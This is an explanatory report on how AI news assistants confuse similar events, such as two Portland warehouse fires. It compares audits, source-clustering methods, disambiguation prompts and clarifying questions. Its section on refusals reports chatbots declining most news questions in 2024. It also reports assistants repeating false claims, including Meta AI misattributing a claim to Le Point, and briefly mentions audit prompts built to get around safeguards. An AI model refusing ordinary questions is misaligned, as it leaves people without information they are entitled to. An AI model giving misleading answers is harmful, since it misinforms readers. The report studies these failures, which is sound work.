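The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to errors in news answers, includes a category for mistakes in the order or timing of events. These mistakes include conflating different instances of a recurring event, such as the British general elections of 2017 and 2019. Another category covers wrong relations between people, places or institutions. The toolkit illustrates each category with one or two examples, which don't show how common the errors are.

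Assistants had trouble with changing numbers even when only one event was involved. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often "combine information from articles published at different times". For the earthquake, this usually means mixing an old death toll with a new one. With two similar disasters, assistants could mix details of one with details of the other in the same way.

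The organisers did not choose the questions to trick the assistants, and they had to select them well before the test, so the set contained fewer developing stories than an assistant might face during an attack or a fire. But each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have created sourcing problems that an ordinary question would not.

### What the other audits count

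Two audits from 2026 focus on false claims. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. This kind of test might have detected the error about Edward Crabtree, but an assistant could pass it and still merge two accurate reports. Full Fact's 2026 trial mostly found errors about images or video.

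The table shows how each study would treat an assistant that claimed injuries in the Oregon fire had risen from three to eleven.

| Study | What counts as an error | Result | Would the Portland answer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Choosing a wrong option | 11.9% of answers | Only if the question asked about the injuries |
| Renault and colleagues | No direct count, only agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% agreement for Grok | Only if it changed the verdict on a post |
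| EBU | A significant issue in any of five areas | 45% of answers, or 20% for accuracy alone | Yes, under accuracy, if the journalist noticed |
| NewsGuard | Repeating a known false claim | More than 28% | Only if the claim was already spreading |
| Full Fact | A major error about a claim under investigation | 39 errors, with no total | Yes, but without a rate |

None of these studies separately measures how often assistants confuse events when they answer from live posts. DFRLab's analysis comes close because it covered Grok's public replies during the Israel-Iran war, but its detailed rates concern a single fake video. AmbigDocs counted merged answers, but it used Wikipedia passages instead of news.

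These rates can't be averaged because they measure different abilities. The same assistant might choose the right option on 95% of BBC questions, repeat a false claim in a quarter of NewsGuard's tests and leave out a source in a third of its answers.

### The age of the tested models

Companies have already replaced many of the models in these studies. The EBU tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. By February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues were testing GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Google and Anthropic have also released successors to Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Grok's revised agreement figure is for Grok 3, which is older than the Grok 4 model in the BBC test.

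Current assistants probably make fewer basic mistakes about the news than earlier ones did. The BBC rated answers from the same four products in December 2024 and again in mid-2025, and the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure. The BBC tested paid versions of some products in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

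A newer model may search the same sources as an older one. In February 2026, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the BBC's restrictions on automated access and each company's compliance with them. A better model may recognise that the state is missing, but if it can't open the report that names the state, it will still need another source to find out which Portland had the fire.

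## Does grouping sources by event before answering help?

Source clustering groups retrieved documents by the event they report before the model writes an answer. Grouping the four Portland posts this way could give the model P4 together with P3, which names the state that P4 leaves out. In tests, models answered news questions more accurately when given correctly grouped facts. It is much less certain that a system can group live posts correctly.

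### How source clustering works

A basic clustering program processes documents one at a time as they arrive. It records each document's text, the names in it, its place and its time, then compares the document with the existing groups. The program adds the document to the most similar group if their similarity is above a threshold, and otherwise starts a new group.

The Portland posts name no people or organisations, so a simple similarity score for two posts can average three numbers. The first is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, leaving out "on", "in", "now" and "still". The second is 1 if both posts name the same state, 0 if they name different states, and 0.5 if either names none. The third falls from 1 to 0 as the time between the posts grows to 24 hours.

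| Pair | Text | Place | Time | Score | Same fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 and P4 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.68 | Yes |
| P1 and P2 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 | Yes |
| P2 and P4 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | No |
| P2 and P3 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.43 | No |
| P1 and P4 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.38 | No |
| P1 and P3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | No |

The program compares a post with a group by averaging the post's scores with each member of the group. P1 always starts the first group, and the grouping of the other posts depends on the threshold.

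| Threshold | P2 | P3 | P4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (loose) | Joins P1 (0.62) | Joins P1 and P2 (0.35) | Joins the other three (0.50) | One group for both fires |
| 0.5 | Joins P1 (0.62) | Starts a group | Joins P3 (0.68) | Correct |
| 0.65 (strict) | Starts a group | Starts a group | Joins P3 (0.68) | P1 and P2 separated |

The loose threshold could be worse than no clustering, because the program presents all four posts to the model as one story. The strict threshold keeps the injury counts apart, but it also separates P2 from the only post that names Oregon.

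The middle threshold works because the posts about each fire appeared close together in time. Suppose someone in Oregon writes "Portland warehouse fire extinguished" at 11:00 on Sunday. This post scores 0.42 with the Oregon group and 0.64 with the Maine group, so the program puts it in the Maine group. The assistant may then report that the Maine fire is out while it is still burning. Giving time less weight would help with this post but would make P2 and P4 look more alike.

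The approach dates from the late 1990s, when computer scientists in a US research programme called Topic Detection and Tracking built systems that followed topics through streams of news. One of the programme's tasks was first-story detection, or recognising the first report of a new event. The grouping program above does this whenever a post starts a new group. At the loose threshold, it misses P3, the first report of the Maine fire.

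Later work on clustering news streams kept this basic structure but changed how programs represent and compare articles. SCStory, a 2023 system, learns to represent news stories from unlabelled articles. Other recent systems use language models to update a timeline as each article arrives.

### StreamBench: sorting a week of news

The most direct evidence comes from StreamBench, a test that Lee and colleagues, who also described the possible mix-up between the Dixie and Bootleg wildfires, published in March 2026. It contains 15,354 articles about 605 events in six long-running news stories. Three of the stories are from 2016 and three are from 2024 and 2025. They include California's wildfires, martial law in South Korea and two US presidential elections. The 2016 election accounts for 74% of the articles.

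StreamBench calls the Dixie Fire a topic and each development in it an event. Its clustering task is to sort articles into 200 topics, which tests whether a model can keep two wildfires apart. For the newer stories, Lee and colleagues took the first topics from the structure of Wikipedia pages, then used a similarity score to assign each remaining event to the closest topic. Some of the "correct" groups therefore come from that score.

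The models worked on seven days of news at a time. They read the articles one by one, assigned each to an existing topic or a new one, and updated the topic's keywords. Lee and colleagues varied the number of articles per event from one to ten and scored the groups with B-cubed F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The average score for four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) fell from 86 with one article per event to 70 with three and 68 with ten. Three large models (70 to 123 billion) stayed between 82 and 87. The models then repeated the task with "structural cues", which were short lists of the people, places, results and other details of each event. The table shows the results for the newer stories.

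| Model | One article per event | Ten articles per event | Ten articles, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.0 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.9 | 60.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.9 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.5 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

Size doesn't fully explain the decline, because Gemma 3 4B improved as the number of articles rose and finished level with the large models. With ten articles per event, the cues raised the small models' average by 4.4 points across all six stories, but that gain came from Gemma 2 2B, and the other three small models got slightly worse on average.

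The falling scores may also come more from false splits than from false merges. A model that puts every article in its own group scores 100 on a topic with one article that week, but only 18 on a topic with ten. The penalty for merging everything depends on the number of topics and their relative sizes, not on the number of articles in each. A seven-day window held only about 2.4 topics on average, and merging two topics of equal size still scores 67, so a model that barely separates anything can score fairly well.

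### Did the cues cause false splits or false merges?

Lee and colleagues report that the cues reduced "over-clustering" in the small models from 34.2% to 24.3%, while "under-clustering" rose by 5.6 percentage points. They define over-clustering as splitting topics into too many groups, but their discussion describes its reduction as fewer mergers and the rise in under-clustering as more splits.

If the discussion is right, the cues made models more cautious about merging but also caused some false splits. If the definition is right, the cues made models merge more, which would increase the risk of answers like the Portland one.

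The results for three medium-sized models fit the definition better. With the cues, these models made too many groups only 0.6% of the time, down from 16.9%. Their B-cubed scores were also within a point of each other for every number of articles, in both the old and the new stories. This would happen if all three models were putting almost everything into one group, which could be checked by looking at the groups.

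The models often got even the number of groups wrong. With the cues, the small models formed the right number of groups 39.0% of the time, and the best result for the large models was 51.2%.

### Do correct groups improve the answers?

The evidence is clearer for question answering than for clustering. StreamBench has 1,087 four-option multiple-choice questions about the results of events and about people or situations that changed over time. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of input for two of the models.

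| Input | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| All articles from the period | 80.3% | 89.7% |
| Only articles similar to the question (plain retrieval) | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Key facts in one list | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| The same facts, grouped by event | 88.3% | 95.3% |

The last two rows use the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of grouping. For Qwen2.5 72B, grouping cut errors from 7.6% to 4.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to organisation, but in the table, grouping accounts for only about half of Qwen's gain over the unsorted articles and about three-eighths of Gemma's. The rest came from having the key facts.

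The questions also favour the cues. The researchers took the correct answers from fields in the cues, such as people, places and results, so a model with the cues had a short list that contained the answer. This inflates the gain over ordinary articles but doesn't affect the comparison between grouped and ungrouped facts.

The benefit depended on the type of question. The cues raised accuracy by 11.1 points on questions that required counting across several events and by 7.8 points on questions about which event came first, but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions about the most recent update. Questions about who currently held a position still had an error rate of 21%. One model, when asked for Israel's deputy defence minister, chose someone from an earlier event even though its cues included the right name. Similarly, an assistant could give an old injury count for the Oregon fire even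 if the posts about the fire were perfectly grouped.

The results also don't show how often grouping prevented a model from taking a fact from the wrong topic. They may not apply to cases like the two Portland fires, which differ mainly by state. Most StreamBench topics differ in more than location, and Qwen's accuracy was slightly higher without place names in the cues (95.5%) than with them (95.3%).

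Grouping improved the content of written summaries more than their form. In GPT-4o-mini's scores of the large models' summaries, the cues raised faithfulness to the sources by 11.5% and coverage of important facts by 9.2%, but coherence did not change meaningfully.

These results are hard to apply to live events, mainly because Lee and colleagues built the cues in advance. GPT-4o extracted them with complete information about each event, and people checked them. Nobody can do this for a fire that started an hour ago. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less help. Qwen2.5 72B already answered nine out of ten questions correctly without the cues.

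### Asking a model about pairs of reports

A live system has to form its own groups. One way is to ask a language model whether two reports describe the same event. *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build news timelines. A model first extracts the event, the people or organisations involved, the place, the date and the result from each article, then writes a one-sentence summary. For each new summary, the system finds similar earlier ones and asks the model whether each pair describes the same event. If the answer is yes, the two go into the same group.

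For the Portland posts, the extraction step would put "Maine" in P3's summary even if the state appeared late in a long article. But it could also introduce a mistake. Lyu and colleagues checked 1,500 ordinary summaries by language models and found that 28.6% contained something the article didn't support. If the extraction step wrongly added "Oregon" to P4's summary, the model would compare the wrong event, however carefully it judged each pair.

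*NTS-CoT* produced better timelines than LLM-TLS, an earlier system based on language models. Its F1 scores for choosing the right dates on three collections of news were 0.541, 0.305 and 0.230, compared with 0.512, 0.288 and 0.209 for LLM-TLS. These gains are little evidence about the effect of grouping, because LLM-TLS also groups events with a language model, and Lyu and colleagues based NTS-CoT on it. They didn't measure the accuracy of the groups. When they chose dates without using the size of the groups, performance fell only slightly.

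Other work suggests that pairs are at least a sensible way to divide the task. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, asked 14 openly available models to find statements that agreed or conflicted across two texts. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored an F1 of 61.1% for agreements and 48.6% for conflicts. Even small models did much better when they were given a pair and only had to judge it. But the texts in each pair mostly covered the same event or subject, so the test included few cases like the two fires.

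Min and colleagues estimated how much *TimelineAgent*, their system for dating events before comparing them, could gain from better grouping. They replaced its groups with the correct ones and left its other steps unchanged. The timeline score rose from 42.9 to 56.1 for questions about crises such as earthquakes and fires, but only from 37.9 to 42.1 for questions about a person or organisation. They suggest that crisis coverage depends more on grouping because it contains many repeated mentions of similar events within a short period.

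Giving the system the right set of relevant events, instead of the correct grouping, raised the crisis score even more, to 69.8. An assistant that groups its sources perfectly can still fail because it missed the important report or included an irrelevant one.

### Keeping every mention separate

Another design avoids false merges by keeping each mention separate. Many retrieval systems store information as a graph, in which each person, place or thing is a point and lines show how they are related. These systems usually combine all mentions of a name into one point, so a graph of the Portland posts could connect a single "Portland" to both a fire with three injured people and a fire with eleven.

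Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency*, proposed a graph that keeps a separate point for each passage in which a name appears. It also stores events as points and links each mention of a name to the events in the same passage. The "Portland" in P1 would then link to the fire with three injuries, and the "Portland" in P3 to the fire with eleven. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant points, follows their links one step, and passes the connected text to the model.

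Researchers tested the system, called E²RAG, on 497 questions about nine works of fiction. Stories pose a similar problem because characters change. For example, Hermione Granger is strict about school rules at the start of the first Harry Potter book but later breaks them, and a system that combines every mention of her may describe her only as she was at the start. Three language models graded each answer from 1 to 10.

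| System | Average grade | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 6.60 | 1.4 |
| E²RAG | 6.71 | 7.5 |
| GraphRAG (best version) | 6.82 | 93.2 |
| LightRAG (best version) | 6.88 | 6.2 |
| E²RAG with a drafted answer | 7.13 | 8.7 |

Keeping mentions separate improved the grade by only 0.11 over plain retrieval, and two systems that combine mentions did better. E²RAG came first only when the model also drafted a possible answer from memory and used it to improve the search. Drafting from memory is riskier with breaking news, because a model with no training data on the Oregon fire might draft an answer about another warehouse fire and then search for matching details.

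Building the graph also takes computation. For one novel, *The Phantom of the Opera*, E²RAG processed about 808,000 tokens, compared with 456,000 for LightRAG and 1.3 million for GraphRAG. And a graph that never merges mentions doesn't record that P1 and P2 describe the same fire, so the model has to work this out when it writes the answer.

### One agent for each document

Wang and colleagues' MADAM-RAG, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score on ambiguous names from 51.5% to 63.0%, also keeps sources separate. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and combines them into one, with an explanation. The agents read this and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

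If several agents are asked when Michael Jordan was born, one might answer 1963 from a page about the basketball player and another 1956 from a page about a professor. The aggregator should keep both answers. If a third agent answers 1998 from a false page about the basketball player, the aggregator should reject that answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this combination of problems with RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions about ambiguous names. On average, a question has 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. Some right answers have three supporting documents and others only one. The table shows how often each method gave all the right answers and none of the planted wrong ones. Astute RAG, an earlier method, groups documents that agree with each other and then answers from the most reliable group.

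| Test and model | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| AmbigDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 39.8% | 52.7% |
| AmbigDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 15.0% | 63.0% |
| RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| RAMDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

Astute RAG's results show that how a system uses its groups matters as much as how it forms them. With all three models, it did worse on AmbigDocs than a single prompt, probably because choosing one group discards correct answers about the other people. An assistant asked about "the Portland warehouse fire" needs both the Oregon group and the Maine group. If the user specifies Oregon, it needs only the Oregon group, but the most reliable or best-supported group may be the one about Maine.

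MADAM-RAG did best in every row, but on RAMDocs it beat a single prompt by only two to six percentage points. It also handled cases better where one right answer had more supporting documents than the other, which matters when one event gets most of the posts. Accuracy fell sharply for all three methods as the number of false documents rose from one to three, although MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate.

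Giving each post its own agent would stop the model from immediately joining P1 and P4 into a story about rising injuries. The agent that reads P4 can report only that eleven people were hurt in a city called Portland. But the aggregator would still have to match that answer with P3's, which requires the same decision about which posts belong together.

### What the designs cost

Wang and colleagues don't report how much time or computing power MADAM-RAG needs, and Lyu and colleagues say their method takes more of both but give no figure. The table uses the steps in each design to work out how many times it would call a language model for 20 posts. It assumes that each post is short enough not to be split and that the pairwise method compares each post with up to five earlier ones.

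| Design | Calls for 20 posts | Can later questions reuse the work? |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in one prompt | 1 | No |
| Sorting posts into groups one by one, as in StreamBench | 20, plus the answer | Yes |
| Extraction and pairwise judgements, as in *NTS-CoT* | Up to 125, plus the answer | Yes |
| Graph of entities and events | 40, plus at least 2 per question | Yes |
| One agent per post (MADAM-RAG) | 42 to 63 | No |

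Many of these calls can run at the same time, so 60 calls need not take 60 times as long as one, but MADAM-RAG's rounds have to run one after another. *TimelineAgent* is also slow. It needs about 2.1 times as many reasoning steps as a simpler system with the same stages, and a full run took around ten hours.

On X, many users may ask about the same event within minutes. A company could group the posts once and use the groups for every answer, which would make even the pairwise method practical. But any mistake in the groups would affect all those answers.

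### How a stored mistake persists

Suppose the program uses the loose threshold of 0.3 and wrongly adds P3 to the Oregon group at 9:15 on Sunday. Its developers notice that it merges too much and raise the threshold to 0.45 before P4 arrives. P4 would score only 0.41 against P1 and P2 alone, which is too low to join the group. With P3 in the group, P4 scores 0.50 and joins as well. Each new post about Maine that joins then makes the group more similar to the next post about Maine.

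The merger also changes what the system stores about the group. A program that updates keywords as in StreamBench could now list both "Oregon" and "Maine", and a summary of the group could show injuries rising from three to eleven. If the assistant works from this summary instead of the posts, it cannot notice the two states, even if its model would have noticed them in the posts.

StreamBench scores each seven-day window separately, so it doesn't measure the effect of carrying groups over from earlier windows. Lee and colleagues list a test of this as future work.

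In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of handling graph entries that seem to refer to the same thing. Direct merging keeps one entry, adds the others' descriptions and connections to it, and deletes the rest. Synonym linking keeps all the entries and links them. Direct merging often led to better answers because the system had fewer duplicates to search through, so developers might choose it even though it is hard to undo.

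Removing about 40% of the graph entries generally helped. A language model compared answers from the cleaned and original graphs and rated the cleaned version better overall 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the system and subject. On two of the four collections, removing as many as 70% of the entries did not make the answers worse.

That is a poor guide for news about similar events. The judge rated how comprehensive, diverse and useful the answers were, and the material covered subjects such as agriculture and law. An answer about farming may be no worse if the graph combines two closely related terms, but combining two fires gives one of them the wrong number of injured people. A system that uses synonym links can recover both fires by removing the bad link, while one that merges them directly can do so only if it recorded where each detail came from.

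### What re-clustering would need

Re-clustering means forming the groups again after more information arrives. To do this, the system has to keep the original posts with their times, authors and reply threads, and link every stored fact to the post that supports it. If it has kept only "Portland warehouse fire: three injured, eleven injured", it can't regroup the posts.

Running the same program again may not separate the Oregon posts from the Maine posts. The average score between the two groups is 0.38, so a program with a threshold of 0.3 would merge them again, even if it compared all four posts at once. It needs either a higher threshold or new evidence, such as a reply from P4's author naming Maine.

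A rule against grouping posts that name different states would also have kept P3 out of the Oregon group. P4 would then have joined P3, because it scores higher with P3 than with the Oregon posts. But the rule could split posts about a single wildfire that crosses a state border, and it would mishandle an article that compares the two Portland fires and names both states. That article is useful evidence that there are two events if the system can assign its sentences to different groups.

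Re-clustering every post whenever a new one arrives would take a lot of computation for large groups. A system could save work by rechecking only suspicious groups, such as those that mention two places or contain injury counts from posts that share no named location. After splitting a group, the system would have to rebuild the keywords and summaries based on that group. It would also need a record of which answers used the old group, so that it could correct answers users have already received.

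## Do disambiguation prompts, clarifying questions and refusals help?

Grouping sources and repairing the groups both take extra software. A simpler option is to instruct the model to work out which fire each post describes, ask the user which fire they mean, or decline to answer. Tests on database records show that instructions can change how often a model merges different things. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of such instructions on live events.

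### Merge by default or separate by default

A model that compares two reports needs a rule for missing details, and two systems from 2026 use opposite rules.

In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) asked language models to decide whether two records from sanctions lists and similar databases described the same person, company or other entity. Under the standard prompt, the model must look for conflicts, such as different dates or ID numbers, and answer that the records match if it finds none. The prompt includes the line "absence of data is NOT evidence of difference".

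This default suits sanctions lists, where one person often appears several times with different details missing. Some records also contain details that show whether two entries refer to the same person. Pakistan's list of banned persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, who have different national ID numbers and different fathers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IA-RAG*, use a stricter rule in a system that answers questions about when things happened, often in people's careers. The system's prompt forbids merging two records if they name different organisations or if there is a gap in time between them. For example, the system can merge a record that a footballer played for AC Milan in 2010 with one about his contract there from 2010 to 2012, but it must keep jobs at Yale and Harvard separate.

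Neither team tested its rule on news posts, but the wording of the prompts suggests how a model would handle the two Portland fires. P1 reports three people injured in Portland, Oregon, and P4 reports eleven "now hurt" in a Portland warehouse fire. Under the first rule, the model would merge the posts, because the missing state in P4 doesn't count as a difference and the higher number could be an update. Under the second rule, it would keep them separate because of the 18 hours between them.

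The table applies both rules to every pair of posts. It treats the time of each post as the time of the event, which is a strict reading of the second rule.

| Pair | Same fire? | Merge unless details conflict | Separate if there is a time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | Yes | Merge | Separate (wrong) |
| P3 and P4 | Yes | Merge | Separate (wrong) |
| P1 and P3 | No | Separate | Separate |
| P1 and P4 | No | Merge (wrong) | Separate |
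| P2 and P3 | No | Merge (wrong) | Separate |
| P2 and P4 | No | Merge (wrong) | Separate |

The first rule makes three false merges and no false splits, while the second makes two false splits and no false merges. A model might avoid one of the splits by noticing that "still burning" in P2 refers to a fire that had already started. But the second rule would also separate P1 from a genuine Sunday update. If injuries in Oregon had risen to five, the assistant might keep reporting three or describe a second fire there.

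The first rule's mistakes can be detected because P4 matches both P1 and P3, which conflict with each other, so the three posts can't all describe one fire. A model that could answer "unclear" as well as "same" or "different" could give that answer for P4.

### What tests on records show

GPT-5 Nano, a small model, reached an F1 of about 95% with the merge-by-default prompt. (Smith and colleagues give 94.95% in one place and 95.24% in another.) That is only about 8 points above the 87.0% that a program would score by always answering "same", since 76.9% of the pairs were true matches.

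How often a model merged different records is a more useful measure of conflation. The table shows this rate, calculated from the published results, which all used the same prompt.

| Model | Different pairs wrongly merged | Matching pairs wrongly separated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

GPT-5 Nano merged more than a quarter of the pairs it should have kept apart. Claude Opus 4.5 made the opposite error, keeping apart pairs it should have merged, even though its instructions favoured merging. Smith and colleagues found that language models often treated small data-entry errors, such as a date that was off by one, as real conflicts. Similarly, a model might separate two reports of one fire because one dates it to Saturday night and the other to Sunday morning.

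Changing the prompt had a large effect on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Smith and colleagues used a program that rewrites a prompt, tests the new versions on sample pairs and keeps the best. Llama's precision and recall imply that the share of non-matching pairs it wrongly merged fell from 37% to about 6%. The share of matching pairs it wrongly separated rose from 1% to 6%, and its F1 rose only from 94.1% to 95.9%.

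This is good evidence that a prompt can prevent false merges, though it also causes some false splits. Which wording to use is less clear, because the paper prints only the prompt that the program wrote for a different model. Rewritten prompts hardly changed the results for GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5.

There is less evidence for the strict merge rule. IA-RAG answered 66.0% of questions correctly on ComplexTR, a test of complicated questions about time, compared with 55.6% for the next best system. But its developers never tested the rule separately, so it may have contributed little to the gain.

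IA-RAG also tells the model to "assume continuity" if no source mentions a change. This is sensible for someone who holds a public office, but it would be risky for breaking news. A model that applied it to P2 could report that the Oregon fire was still burning long after it was out.

### A sample disambiguation prompt

A disambiguation prompt makes the model establish which event each source describes before it answers. One for news might read:

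> Before you answer, list for each source the place (including the state or country), the date of the event, the people or organisations involved, and any numbers. Copy only what the source states, and write "not stated" for anything missing. Then mark each pair of sources as the same event, different events or unclear. Describe a number as rising or falling only if both figures clearly belong to the same event. If you use a source that could belong to another event, say so in the same sentence.

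For the Portland posts, a correct list would show "not stated" for the state in P2 and P4. It would also show that P3 and P4 both report eleven people injured, which is a reason to group them. The assistant could then answer that three people were injured in Oregon and eleven in a separate fire in Maine.

If the search had returned only P1 and P4, the prompt couldn't have supplied the missing state. The best available answer would have been accurate but left the user to find out which state the warehouse fire was in: "A post on Saturday reported three people injured in the Oregon fire. A newer post reports eleven injured in a Portland warehouse fire but doesn't name the state."

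The prompt can fail if the model treats the posts as being about one fire and fills in "Oregon" for P4. Ordinary software could catch this mistake by checking whether each copied detail appears in the post. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a similar check in a tool that builds a profile of a named expert from public sources. In eight runs, the tool removed 41 of 311 quotations because they didn't match the source text closely enough. In a separate test, a quotation passed the check even though the profile credited it to the wrong source. A text match therefore doesn't show that the words belong to the right person or event.

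The closest evidence on written passages comes from AmbigDocs, the test of shared names. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4 merge far fewer answers but hardly helped the other four models.

### Asking which event the user means

Sometimes the user's question is ambiguous. Someone who asks about "the Portland warehouse fire" could mean either of two fires. The assistant can ask which one they mean or answer for both.

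AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, helped establish the second approach. Systems tested on it must find every plausible answer to an ambiguous question and rewrite the question to make the meaning of each answer clear. Models still did poorly at this in AmbigDocs, where even GPT-4 gave complete answers to fewer than half the questions.

MIMEO uses a disambiguation prompt. Before it collects any material about an expert, it runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user chooses from a list. If no user is present, the program stops and prints the setting needed to specify the right person. Kassis gives the example of an economist and a basketball coach whose work the tool might otherwise combine in one profile. His main results concern the finished profiles, so they don't show how often this check is right.

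Stopping makes sense for a tool that takes about seven minutes to build a file someone may use for months. It is less practical for a quick question about the news, and it has two further limits:

- The assistant has to know that there is something to ask. If its search returned only posts about Oregon, it would have no reason to mention Maine.
- The user may not be able to help. Someone who has already specified Oregon can't tell the assistant which fire P4 describes.

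In a private chat, a clarifying question takes the user a few seconds to answer. Claude's app may have a dedicated feature for asking one. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists the tools available to Claude, including one called "ask_user_input_v0". The list doesn't show when Claude uses it.

Clarifying questions are harder to use in Grok's public replies on X, where a user typically tags Grok under someone else's post and gets one reply. If that reply is a question, the user has to return and answer it, and anyone who reads the thread in the meantime finds no information. It is usually better for Grok to cover both possibilities in that reply, for example "Three people were injured in the Oregon fire and eleven in the Maine fire."

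### Refusing to answer

Most chatbots declined the majority of news and political questions in 2024, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that refusals and other non-answers fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which led chatbots to answer more questions but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

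The change also produced more correct answers. NewsGuard sorts responses into those that repeat a false claim, non-answers, and debunks, which correctly reject the claim. The table adds two monthly reports, NewsGuard (2025) for June and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July. The debunk figures for both Augusts were calculated by subtracting the other two categories from the total.

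| Month | False claim | No answer | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Fewer refusals didn't always mean more false answers. Both fell between June and July 2025, and Axios reported that Claude's share of false answers was the same in August 2025 as a year earlier. The false claims in NewsGuard's test change over time, and some months' claims may be harder to reject than others. NewsGuard also includes questions that assume the claim is true and prompts designed to get around safeguards, so the results are not error rates for ordinary questions. The test also doesn't measure whether assistants confuse different events or people.

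Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm false answers and refusals do. Suppose a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and a refusal does neither. For every 100 questions, the more cautious chatbots of August 2024 would score 51 − 18 = 33, slightly better than the 65 − 35 = 30 for those of August 2025. But if a refusal does half as much harm as a false answer, the 2024 score falls to 17.5, while the 2025 score stays at 30.

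Refusals can be harmful in an emergency. A person who lives near the Oregon warehouse may need to know whether the fire is spreading, and without an answer they might search the same confusing posts themselves. A false answer can be worse, for example if the assistant mistakes an evacuation order in Maine for one in Oregon. An assistant should therefore require stronger evidence to report an evacuation order than to report the number of people injured. If it can't tell which city an order applies to, it can direct the user to the local fire service.

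Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on unrelated instructions. Kassis asked Claude Sonnet 5 about 20 obscure views held by well-known researchers. Without instructions, it sometimes declined and never gave a wrong position. With a short instruction naming the expert, it gave a wrong position in one to three answers, depending on which model graded them. The difference is small, but all four graders found it. A prompt that encourages a confident style might make an assistant less likely to admit that P4 doesn't name a state.

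### Waiting, or answering in part

An assistant could also wait before answering, but this helps only if the missing information arrives in the meantime. If P4's author soon replied to a question by naming Maine, a short delay would prevent the Portland error. Waiting alone would not have prevented the Edward Crabtree error, because the real rescuer's name was already public when Grok first gave the false one.

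A partial answer is often more useful than not answering or delaying the answer. The assistant can report the three injuries in Oregon and leave out any claim that the number has risen. If it includes the uncertain figure, it has to put the warning close to it.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found. NPR didn't count this as a successful debunk, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen the false claim without the caveat.

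### What the published instructions cover

A system prompt is the text a company gives a model at the start of a conversation to guide its behaviour. The published prompts for Grok and Claude contain advice about recent events and disputed claims, but the passages below include no instruction to check whether two reports describe the same event.

In July 2025, Grok 4's prompt told it to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. The prompt, which Willison quotes, also told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". Fortune (2025) reports that an earlier version had warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. According to the technology site The Decoder, xAI changed the instructions on sources again on 11 July and reversed course four days later.

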